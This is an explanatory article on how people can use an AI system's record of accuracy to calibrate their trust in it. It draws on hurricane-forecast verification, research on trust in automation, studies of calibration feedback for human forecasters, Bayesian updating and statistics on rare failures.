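# Using an AI system's track record to calibrate how much people trust it

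## What it means to trust an AI system as much as its record warrants

People who use an AI system, or who oversee its use, can use its record of how often it has been right to adjust how much they rely on it. The aim is to rely heavily on an accurate system and little on an inaccurate one. Researchers call this calibrated trust or calibrated reliance, and they took much of their vocabulary from older work on weather forecasting, the psychology of judgment and industrial automation.

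Hurricane forecasting offers a concrete case. In early October 2026 Hurricane Isaias was heading for the US Gulf Coast. Conventional computer models at first put its landfall toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model put it on the western Florida Panhandle, as Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported. A forecaster at the National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US forecast, had to decide how far to follow the AI model before anyone could know which track was right. (The storm came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle.)

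The center also has people who decide which tools its forecasters should use. Its science operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service that the center and its partners verified and tested AI tools before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began to use the tools as guidance during the 2025 season, as they gained experience. The people who oversee these tools have to judge how much testing is enough and how closely to keep checking afterwards.

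Both of them have an unusually good record to use. The center publishes an annual scorecard of official forecasts and models, most recently *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). James Franklin, a former branch chief there, shares running figures during the season. By his analysis, the DeepMind model was the best of 2025 on both track and intensity, and it beat the official track forecasts (Local 10, *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out*, 2025). It led all other publicly available guidance on track again through early September 2026 (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). The forecaster therefore had good grounds for giving the model's Isaias track a lot of weight, but exactly how much is still an open question.

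### From an answer to a decision

A track record can help only through a sequence of steps. The system gives an answer, the outcome later becomes known, and someone records the two together. A person then reads the record, revises their belief about the system's accuracy, and decides whether to rely on its next answer.

Anyone can check a hurricane track forecast within days by measuring how far the storm was from its predicted position. The official track forecast made four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency. The DeepMind model's tracks for Melissa were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, according to the same slides. Local 10 reported that the model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts.

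Every step can fail. An answer may be too vague to score. The outcome may never be known, or may be known only when somebody acted on the answer. Whoever keeps the record may leave out awkward cases. A reader may misunderstand a percentage, or let one recent error outweigh a year of correct answers. Even someone with an accurate belief about the system may act as before, out of habit or for lack of time.

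### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The idea of matching trust to capability developed in work on autopilots and factory controllers. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* brought together the scattered research on it and gave the field the framework that most later authors start from. The paper opens with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust also caused losses, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

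They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when that someone is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that can follow. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt the controller but leave it running because they doubt their own skill more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds motives for reliance that have little to do with accuracy, such as saving time or exploring what a system can do.

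For this reason, watching what people do is better than asking them about trust in a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) points out that an observer also has to compare people's behavior with evidence about the system, and that some people refuse to use an accurate system on principle, not because they misjudge its accuracy.

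Lee and See write that people base their trust in automation on its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A track record is direct evidence only of performance. Their design recommendations, which they call tentative, include showing the automation's past performance and how that performance depends on the situation.

They also describe a feedback loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. This loop is stronger for some systems than for others. A forecaster who ignores a model's predicted track can still see afterwards whether it was right, but an operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it.

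### Too much, too little, and the right amount

Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers count these cases in different ways. Suppose a person makes a first judgment, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision, and all three are wrong. Raees and Papangelis explain that the older method counts this as overreliance, although the person may have made the same mistake without the advice. A newer method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only cases in which either the first judgment or the advice is right, but not both. Of the 22 experiments, ten use the older method, ten use the newer one and two use a third, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different studies.

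*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added to get a total error rate. They are also averages over easy and hard situations. When two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%.

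Calibrated reliance means relying on the system only where it is more likely to be right than the alternative. A person can do this and still follow some wrong answers. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person working alone would be right in 60, and there is no way to tell in advance which of the system's answers are wrong. Following the system every time produces ten instances of overreliance, but 30 fewer errors than ignoring it. Raees and Papangelis would not call such blanket compliance appropriate, and they would have a point if the person could spot some of the ten wrong answers. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't identify those ten, so their standard is too demanding for someone who has only that figure to go on.

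How accurate a person would be without the system matters just as much. Someone who is right 95% of the time unaided has no reason to defer to a system that is right 90% of the time.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

In the study of probability forecasts, a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and so on. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky to show that a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. A doctor announces before every birth that there is a 50% chance of a boy. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is calibrated but lacks discrimination, also called resolution. Discrimination is the ability to tell the cases that will turn out one way from those that will turn out the other.

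The Brier score combines the two. For each forecast, take the stated probability *f* and the outcome *d*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average of (*f* − *d*)², and lower is better. Suppose ten births, five of them boys. One doctor says 50% every time. A second says "100% boy" five times and "0% boy" five times, and is right on four of each five:

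Always 50%: (10 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25
Always certain, right eight times in ten: (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 = 0.20

The second doctor scores better despite being grossly overconfident. Had the same doctor said 80% and 20% instead of 100% and 0%, the score would have improved from 0.20 to 0.16 without the doctor knowing anything more about babies. Stone and Opel explain that the score is the variability of the event itself, which no forecaster controls, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. For the overconfident doctor, that is 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20. Saying 80% and 20% removes the 0.04 for miscalibration.

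When a person works with an AI system, both the system's confidence scores and the person's beliefs about the system can be calibrated. Confidence scores are the system's own estimates of how likely particular outputs are to be right. A person who expects eight answers in ten to be right, and gets eight, has a calibrated belief even if the system reports no confidence scores. Lee and See applied the vocabulary of calibration to people's trust in a system. In their sense, trust has good resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. They added specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or time. A forecaster with specific trust might follow a model closely on a storm's track, less closely on its intensity, and change how closely they follow it after an upgrade.

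### Measuring how far advice moves people

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a forecaster expects winds of 100 knots, sees that a model predicts 120, and revises the estimate to 108, the forecaster has moved 8 of the 20 knots toward the model's prediction and given its advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The measure works poorly in edge cases. The weight is negative if a person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. If the model had predicted 101 knots, raising the estimate by one knot would count as complete reliance.

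*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way toward an adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Information about quality therefore affects how much people follow advice, but the difference between the worst and best descriptions was only 16 percentage points. The advisers included people as well as algorithms, and a description such as "expert" gives much less information than a track record.

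*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision maker who combines a prior estimate with an adviser's recommendation according to how precise each seems. If *r* is the variance of the person's own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's, the weight on the advice is *r* / (1 + *r*). When the two are equally accurate, *r* is 1 and the weight is one half, so the estimates are simply averaged. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large, so *r* is 4 and the weight rises to 0.8. The formula assumes that neither source leans consistently to one side and that their errors are independent. The errors are not independent if, for example, a forecaster has already looked at the same satellite data as the model. Even with these limits, the formula gives a number for the weight a record warrants, which can be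 compared with the weight people actually give the advice.

### Three kinds of feedback

Stone and Opel distinguish three kinds of information that people can use to learn about accuracy. Outcome feedback reports what happened in a particular case, for example, that Isaias came ashore near Destin. Performance feedback summarizes how accurate or well calibrated a set of judgments was, as a season's average track error does. Environmental feedback describes the task itself, such as which signs predict the outcome. Their example is telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Similarly, a forecaster might learn that weak steering currents make a storm's track hard to predict.

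A track record is performance feedback compiled from many separate outcomes. In the classic experiments on forecasters, people received feedback on their own judgments. A person reading an AI system's record learns about the system's accuracy, but also needs to know their own to make a meaningful comparison.

### How researchers have tried to calibrate trust

By late 2022, there were enough experiments for a broad survey. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) selected 96 papers from more than 1,000. To be included, studies had to compare people's trust with what the system could do. This excluded work that only tried to raise trust, as well as many health papers, leaving just two medical ones. The selected studies were laboratory and online experiments, with no field studies, and few recruited experts.

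Some researchers told participants about a system's reliability before the task or gave them training. Others displayed confidence levels, warnings or explanations during the task, and a few gave feedback on performance afterwards. Most deliberately varied the system's reliability. One experiment, for instance, used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable.

The studies were weakest in how they measured trust. The most common test was whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Participants could pass this test and still seriously overtrust the less reliable system, for example by expecting 85% accuracy from a system that is right 60% of the time and 88% from one that is right 90% of the time. Other studies correlated trust with reliability, which shows whether the two rise together but not whether trust is at the right level. Eighteen papers compared people's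 actual reliance with an ideal amount. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this a straightforward way to identify over- and under-trust, but caution that people may also rely on a system just to save themselves work.

With those limits, the results were mixed. People could generally tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones without help, but in some studies they trusted the poor systems too much and the good ones too little. Telling people about a system in advance often helped. In one driving study, knowing a vehicle's capabilities and limits reduced accidents with the less capable vehicle. Feedback after the task, the closest thing in the survey to a track record, improved calibration in three studies and had no effect in a fourth. Few of the newer experiments follow people long enough to settle the matter. Raees and Papangelis, whose search ran to December 2025, found that most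 still measure reliance one interaction at a time, with little on how it develops as people gain experience with a system.

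## How feedback changes the calibration of human forecasters

In some older studies, psychologists followed human forecasters through many rounds of feedback to see whether learning how their past judgments turned out improves the probabilities they give to new ones. It often does, but mostly by making them less confident in all their judgments. Feedback about past accuracy rarely helps them tell their good judgments from their bad ones.

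### Calibration graphs

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. For each question, participants chose one of two answers and stated the probability that they were right. After every session they received a graph of their stated probabilities against how often they were right, along with their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence. According to Stone and Opel, an experimenter then discussed the results with each person for five to ten minutes.

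Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with training cut to three sessions, showed the same pattern. The two experiments had only 24 trainees between them, and about a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training. What people learned carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

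Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, studied real forecasts rather than quiz questions. Participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. One group received outcome feedback, which showed the scores of the previous week's games next to the group's own predictions. The other groups received performance feedback on their calibration, their discrimination, or a different set of Brier score components, including the gap between a forecaster's average probability for events that happened and for events that did not.

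Only calibration feedback helped much. It improved calibration in a single step, as in the quiz experiments, but here the step came after two rounds of feedback. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and people who were told how well they discriminated did not get better at it. Performance feedback also led people to use rounder probabilities, such as 70% instead of 73%.

*Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) points out that every participant in the experiment received feedback. In the outcome feedback group, overconfidence fell over the four weeks, but Brier scores got worse. Without a comparison group that received no feedback, we cannot tell whether the feedback or the extra experience caused either change.

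### Learning about oneself and learning about the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination respond to different feedback. They showed slides of paintings and sculptures to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students saw two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and gave the probability that the work came from the later one. They judged 100 slides, had a training session, and then judged another 100. Half the slides were easy and half were hard.

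Students in one group each saw a calibration graph of their first 100 answers and discussed it with an experimenter, usually for two to five minutes. The experimenter advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group received environmental feedback, a 30-minute lecture on the typical features of each period. A control group did an unrelated task. The table shows each group's accuracy (the percentage of slides it got right) and overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) before and after training.

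| Training | Hard slides: right | Hard slides: overconfidence | Easy slides: right | Easy slides: overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration graph | 56 → 58 | 19 → 11 | 73 → 75 | 4 → −2 |
| Art history lecture | 57 → 71 | 18 → 18 | 74 → 81 | 4 → 11 |
| None | 58 → 60 | 19 → 17 | 75 → 79 | 5 → 2 |

Seeing their graphs made students less overconfident but did not improve their discrimination, so they were no better at recognizing a Renaissance altarpiece. Afterwards they rarely answered 0% or 100%, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%. Their caution increased clearly more than the control group's only on the hard slides, where the difference only just reached statistical significance.

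The lecture improved discrimination, most of all on the hard slides, but it left the students more confident than their learning justified. On the easy slides, their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points and their confidence by 14. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period too categorically, so students expected to get nearly everything right once they had learned them. The two researchers consider this mistake reasonable, because the students knew they had learned something but had no good way to judge how much.

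Teaching people about art improved their Brier scores, which measure the overall quality of forecasts, at least as much as showing them their own overconfidence. On the hard slides, the average score fell from 0.287 to 0.233 after the art lecture, from 0.293 to 0.259 after the overconfidence graph, and from 0.286 to 0.273 with no training. Only the lecture group improved significantly more than the control group.

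Most other experiments also suggest that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities. In a 1977 study that Stone and Opel review, people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting could tell them apart 71% of the time, against 51% for people who had not. Neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff nor Benson and Önkal found that calibration feedback improved discrimination. A 1988 study by Sharp and colleagues did find that performance feedback improved discrimination, but it excluded every question that participants chose not to answer, more than a third of the total. Stone and Opel think the method probably produced the result.

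### When seeing the outcome is enough

Outcome feedback has improved calibration less consistently than calibration graphs have. In one experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. In another experiment, by Stankov and Crawford, people became more overconfident after getting outcome feedback on a vocabulary test.

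Stone and Opel reconcile the two by suggesting that outcomes help only to the extent that people can tell from them how well they are doing. People who fail several questions that seemed easy will almost certainly notice that they are doing badly, but those who make a fair number of errors on a vocabulary test may overestimate how well they did.

Niu and Harvey tested outcome feedback with a comparison group, which earlier work had lacked. In their first experiment, they analyzed the forecasts of 87 people, who saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country and forecast the next year's rate. Participants also stated the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. They did this for two sets of ten countries. During the first set, people in one group saw the true figure next to their own forecast after each country, while the other group saw no outcomes.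 Neither group saw outcomes during the second set.

The design separates learning from effort. People may try harder when they expect to see their results, but that effect should disappear once the feedback stops. People with no feedback overestimated inflation by 0.38 percentage points on average, compared with 0.22 for people with feedback, and the advantage remained in the second set of countries, after feedback had stopped. However, the second set followed directly after the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for days.

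Feedback also affected overconfidence, mainly by preventing it from growing. Overconfidence was 24 points in both sets for the group that received feedback, but rose from 29 points to 38 for the group that didn't. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second set. Niu and Harvey think that people expect to improve with practice, and that those who saw no outcomes had no reason to drop that expectation.

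Feedback did not make the forecasts themselves more accurate. The average error was 0.88 percentage points in both groups, because the feedback group's forecasts were less biased but more erratic. According to Niu and Harvey, people who see how much actual inflation figures vary tend to imitate that variation in their next forecasts. Feedback would still improve an average of many people's forecasts, since averaging reduces random errors but not shared bias.

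Their second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, gave participants feedback after every country, every second country or every fifth country. The last group received only two rounds of feedback, but this reduced their overestimation of inflation as much as ten rounds did. Some participants received summaries, such as their average overestimate over the last five countries. These reduced the bias in forecasts no more than single outcomes did, although the researchers had expected them to work better. People who received summaries were also about 5 points more overconfident than people who saw single outcomes.

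Feedback gave participants a better idea of how often forecasts succeeded in general, but it did not help them tell which ones would succeed. Some countries' inflation was much easier to predict than others', and people were most overconfident about the hard ones. In the first experiment, feedback lowered overconfidence by about nine points for easy and hard countries alike.

Even the feedback group had a poor general idea of how often the forecasts were accurate. Only about a quarter of the forecasts were within 20% of the true figure. Someone who had learned only that, and said 25% every time, would have had a Brier score of about 0.19. The feedback group averaged 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Part of the reason may be that the feedback gave two inflation rates and left people to work out whether the forecast had been close enough.

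### Why feedback sometimes does nothing

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two large urban areas had more inhabitants and stated how confident they were. One group learned after each choice whether it was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score for each answer and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident. The score used a simplified version of the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group.

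That is hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. One obvious difference is that an experimenter sat down with the trainees of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and of Stone and Opel to explain their graphs, whereas Martin and Mandel wanted a method that could work without a facilitator. Personal explanation may well help, but it isn't essential, since the participants in Niu and Harvey's first experiment had only two lines of text on a screen. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, also report that less than 30 minutes of training with an app modestly reduced overconfidence in a study of 153 business students who made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. The study was exploratory, however, and its result depends on statistical matching of participants.

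The kind of question might affect whether feedback works, but that doesn't seem to explain Martin and Mandel's result. Niu and Harvey found in a review of older experiments that outcome feedback tended to correct people's confidence when all the questions were about the same thing, such as which of two causes of death is more common, but tended to do nothing when the questions came from a general quiz, where the answer to one has little bearing on the next. Martin and Mandel's questions were all about city populations, so the feedback should have worked.

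People's initial level of overconfidence may be a better explanation. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course. The course took three to four hours and included repeated tests with outcome and performance feedback. It also taught the analysts to imagine their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

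The analysts answered two types of question about city populations. In the first, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They were overconfident on these questions, and the course reduced their overconfidence. In the second, they judged whether a statement that one city was larger than another was true, a task much like Martin and Mandel's. They were underconfident on these questions before the course and more underconfident after it. Averaged over both tasks, their bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1, but this overstates the improvement because underconfidence on the second task offset overconfidence on the first.

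An analyst's change on one task was unrelated to their change on the other. Kelly and Mandel infer that the course mostly lowered confidence across the board and did not improve people's judgment of how much confidence an answer deserved. The study had no control group, and the course covered overconfidence far more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better. But in any calibration training experiment where nearly everyone starts out overconfident, a general drop in confidence looks the same as a real gain in skill.

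Perhaps Martin and Mandel's participants were already about as confident as they should have been, so there was little overconfidence for a push toward caution to correct. This fits much of the other evidence. The graph helped Stone and Opel's students most clearly on the hard slides, where they began 19 points overconfident, and Niu and Harvey's participants were overconfident by 24 points or more.

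This is only an inference, though, and it does not fit perfectly. Martin and Mandel found that people who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated, so some of the others presumably had room to improve. Their feedback also included the direction of each person's error, which should have helped the underconfident as much as the overconfident. In an older experiment by Subbotin, also on the sizes of cities and countries, outcome feedback reduced underconfidence on easy pairs but not overconfidence on hard ones. It is safest to expect feedback to help when people are badly overconfident and can see that they are, and to do little otherwise.

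### Forecasters outside the laboratory

The usual examples of well-calibrated people are weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, whom Keren studied in 1987. Kelly and Mandel point out that all of them get prompt feedback. A bridge player knows within minutes whether a contract succeeded, and a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will find out the next day whether it rained.

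Well-calibrated groups such as meteorologists, expert bridge players and bettors differ from other professionals in more than the feedback they get. They make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, and people who are bad at bridge or betting may quit, which leaves a better-calibrated group. Meteorologists are also explicitly trained in calibration, whereas most medical and clinical psychology programs, Stone and Opel note, teach the signs of an illness but offer little guidance on turning that knowledge into probabilities. A comparison between professions therefore cannot separate the effects of feedback from those of practice, selection and training.

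Forecasters who lack feedback can also be underconfident. Intelligence analysts seldom receive timely feedback, yet an analysis of more than 2,000 of their forecasts, cited by Kelly and Mandel, found them underconfident. Analysts may have a reason to hedge in their daily work, since it is harder to blame them for a vague or cautious assessment.

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner comparison. Between 2011 and 2015, a research team called the Good Judgment Project recruited members of the public to estimate the probability of events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned these forecasters to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered, among other things, common biases, how to start from the frequency of similar past events, and how to update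 a forecast on new evidence.

Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10% or 11% in the first year, depending on which of two versions of the training they received, then by 12%, 6% and 7%. But everyone in the tournament could see their own score and their rank within their group. The experiment therefore measured how much training helped people who already had feedback, and we can't tell from it how much the feedback itself helped.

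Untrained forecasters who returned after a year of forecasts, outcomes and rankings did no better than untrained newcomers. In the second year, both groups scored 0.39 on average. In the third, the returning forecasters did slightly worse, with 0.36 against 0.33. (These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are about double what the formula used for the art slides would give.) These results don't show that the year taught them nothing, because the project moved the top 2% of each group into a separate group of "superforecasters" after each year, so the returning forecasters no longer included the best performers.

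Forecasters who revised their estimates more often on each question were more accurate, and Chang and colleagues treat this as evidence that practice improves accuracy. But the forecasters chose how often to revise, so the frequent updaters may have been more motivated. Revised forecasts can also draw on news that was not available earlier.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, used data from the same program. According to Kelly and Mandel's summary, it found that training that included performance feedback was associated with better calibration, mainly because overconfidence fell. Chang and colleagues report that training also improved discrimination. The training achieved more than calibration feedback did in the laboratory, probably because it also taught people how to research a question.

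### From one's own forecasts to an AI system's answers

All these people were learning about their own judgment, so the results apply to an AI system's track record only by analogy, though some of the underlying logic is the same.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, worked out when a perfectly consistent person should expect to be calibrated. If the person never learns the outcomes of a set of similar events, they can expect it only if they regard those events as independent of one another. The answers of an unfamiliar AI system do not meet this condition, because they all depend on how good the system is. A user who thinks that a new system is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time can sensibly give each answer a 75% chance of being right. Yet that user can be certain that 75% will be miscalibrated over many answers, because the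 true rate is either 90% or 60%, and the user can find out which only by learning outcomes.

Learning about an adviser may also be easier than learning to forecast. Niu and Harvey review many experiments in which people predict something from several clues, such as a student's exam grade from past marks and attendance. With more than two or three clues, outcome feedback often doesn't help, and it sometimes makes people's predictions worse. One explanation is that an outcome can show that a prediction was too high but not which clue deserved less weight. When the clues are different advisers' estimates of the answer, people can see which adviser came closer, and they learn faster. A forecaster choosing between two storm models can make the same comparison.

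A summary of past accuracy probably will not show which answers are wrong. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on routine questions, which make up two-thirds of its work, and 50% of the time on unusual ones, so it is right 80% of the time overall. A user who began by giving every answer a 95% chance of being right lowers this to 80% after seeing the record. The user's Brier score improves from about 0.18 to 0.16, and the user no longer trusts the system too much on average. But the user now trusts the routine answers too little and still trusts the unusual ones far too much. Niu and Harvey's participants similarly became less confident about easy and hard countries alike. If the user could tell routine questions from unusual ones and knew the accuracy for each, the score would fall to about 0.12.

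A track record can also make people's calibration worse. The intelligence analysts who were underconfident in their answers about pairs of cities became even more underconfident after a course designed to make them careful. Similarly, a user who already trusts an accurate system too little might trust it even less after seeing a record that emphasizes its errors.

Telling users where a system tends to fail would be the counterpart of the art history lecture, and it is the more likely way to improve discrimination. It may also have the lecture's side effect. A user who learns that a system often makes mistakes on poorly scanned documents could become better at picking out its doubtful answers but too confident about all the others.

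## How much a record proves, and for how long

A track record often provides less evidence than its headline percentage suggests, even to someone who reads it perfectly. A short record is consistent with a wide range of true accuracies, and by the time a record is long enough to give a precise estimate, the system or the work it does may have changed.

### Adding a record to an earlier belief

Suppose a clerk starts using an AI system that copies invoice details into a company's accounts. Similar systems have been right about 70% of the time, so the clerk expects the same of this one but isn't at all sure. The clerk then checks ten invoices and finds that the system got eight right.

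The standard way to combine the two treats the earlier belief as if it came from imaginary past cases. If the clerk's expectation deserves as much weight as ten real observations, it amounts to seven imaginary successes and three imaginary failures. Adding the eight real successes and two real failures gives 15 successes in 20 cases, so the clerk should now expect the system to be right 75% of the time. With *a* imaginary successes, *b* imaginary failures, and *s* real successes in *n* real cases, the new estimate is

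(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*) = (7 + 8) / (7 + 3 + 10) = 0.75.

Statisticians call this Beta–Bernoulli updating. A Bernoulli trial is one that either succeeds or fails, and a beta distribution is the curve that represents the clerk's belief about the success rate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's beliefs about a simulated AI system with this kind of benchmark and found that those beliefs shifted only about half as far as they should have.

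The estimate of 75% is exactly halfway between the 70% the clerk expected and the 80% the clerk saw, because each counts as much as ten cases. If the clerk's expectation had counted as much as 90 cases, the estimate would have risen only to 71%. If it had counted as much as two, the estimate would have risen to 78%. Two sensible people can therefore trust the system to different degrees after seeing the same short record. A longer record makes their estimates closer. After 160 successes in 200 cases, the estimate would be between 77% and 80% for all three weights.

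A failure should change the clerk's estimate more than a success does. From 75%, one more success raises the estimate to 76.2%, but one more failure lowers it to 71.4%, a change three times as large. The clerk expects success three times in four, so a failure is more surprising and gives the clerk more information. Someone who reacts more strongly to an AI system's mistakes than to its successes therefore isn't necessarily being unfair to it. But the reaction should shrink as the record grows. After the clerk has updated the original belief with 200 cases, 160 of them successes, one more failure should lower the estimate by only 0.4 percentage points.

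In this model, the order of the cases makes no difference. Two failures followed by eight successes lead to the same 75% as eight successes followed by two failures. Ignoring the order is reasonable only if the system's chance of being right stays the same. If the clerk suspects that someone changed the system halfway through, the clerk should give recent cases more weight.

### The range of accuracies that fit a record

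The clerk's best guess of 75% is very uncertain. On the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the system's true accuracy is between about 54% and 91%.

Someone who prefers not to start from a prior belief can calculate a confidence interval from the record alone. If a system gets 16 cases right out of 20, the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. With 160 right out of 200, it narrows to roughly 74% to 85%. These figures use Wilson's method, which works better for small records than the simpler textbook formula. If many people each compiled a record and calculated an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

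Both records have a headline figure of 80%, but they can support different decisions. Suppose the clerk gets 70% of invoices right without help. The shorter record is compatible with a system that is much worse than the clerk, while the longer one makes that very unlikely. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. The longer record has ten times as many cases, but its interval is still about a third as wide as the shorter one's.

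The clerk's accuracy is also uncertain, which makes the comparison harder. If the clerk gets 150 invoices right out of 200 and the system gets 160 right out of a different 200, the system is ahead by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 points in the clerk's favor to 13 in the system's. Scoring both on the same invoices usually narrows the interval, because a batch with many hard invoices then lowers both scores.

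All these calculations also assume that the cases are independent, and an AI system's errors often are not. If the system misreads the date format on one invoice from a supplier, it will probably misread the next nine from that supplier too. Suppose the 200 invoices come from 20 suppliers, ten from each, and the correlation between results for the same supplier is 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. The 200 invoices are then about as informative as 54 independent ones, and the interval is nearly twice as wide.

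### Serious errors that rarely happen

Average accuracy is relatively easy to measure because ordinary errors are frequent. Many overseers worry more about rare but very damaging errors, such as paying a large fraudulent invoice. A record with no such errors is reassuring, but less than it may seem.

If a system makes a serious error in a fraction *F* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, about 3/*n*, is the one that makes this chance 5%. A hundred clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that a system pays a fraudulent invoice no more than once in 10,000 cases, the company needs about 30,000 cases with no such payment. If the system makes one such payment, the company needs about 47,000 cases.

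These numbers quickly become impractical for self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organization RAND, calculates how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show with 95% confidence that they match or beat that rate. It does the same for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

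| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

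The figure of 275 million miles follows from the 3/*n* rule, since three divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. It is optimistic because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would still have at least one death more than three times in four.

At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the 3/*n* rule, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Companies now run much larger fleets. At the same pace, 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months but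 would still need ten years to cover 11 billion.

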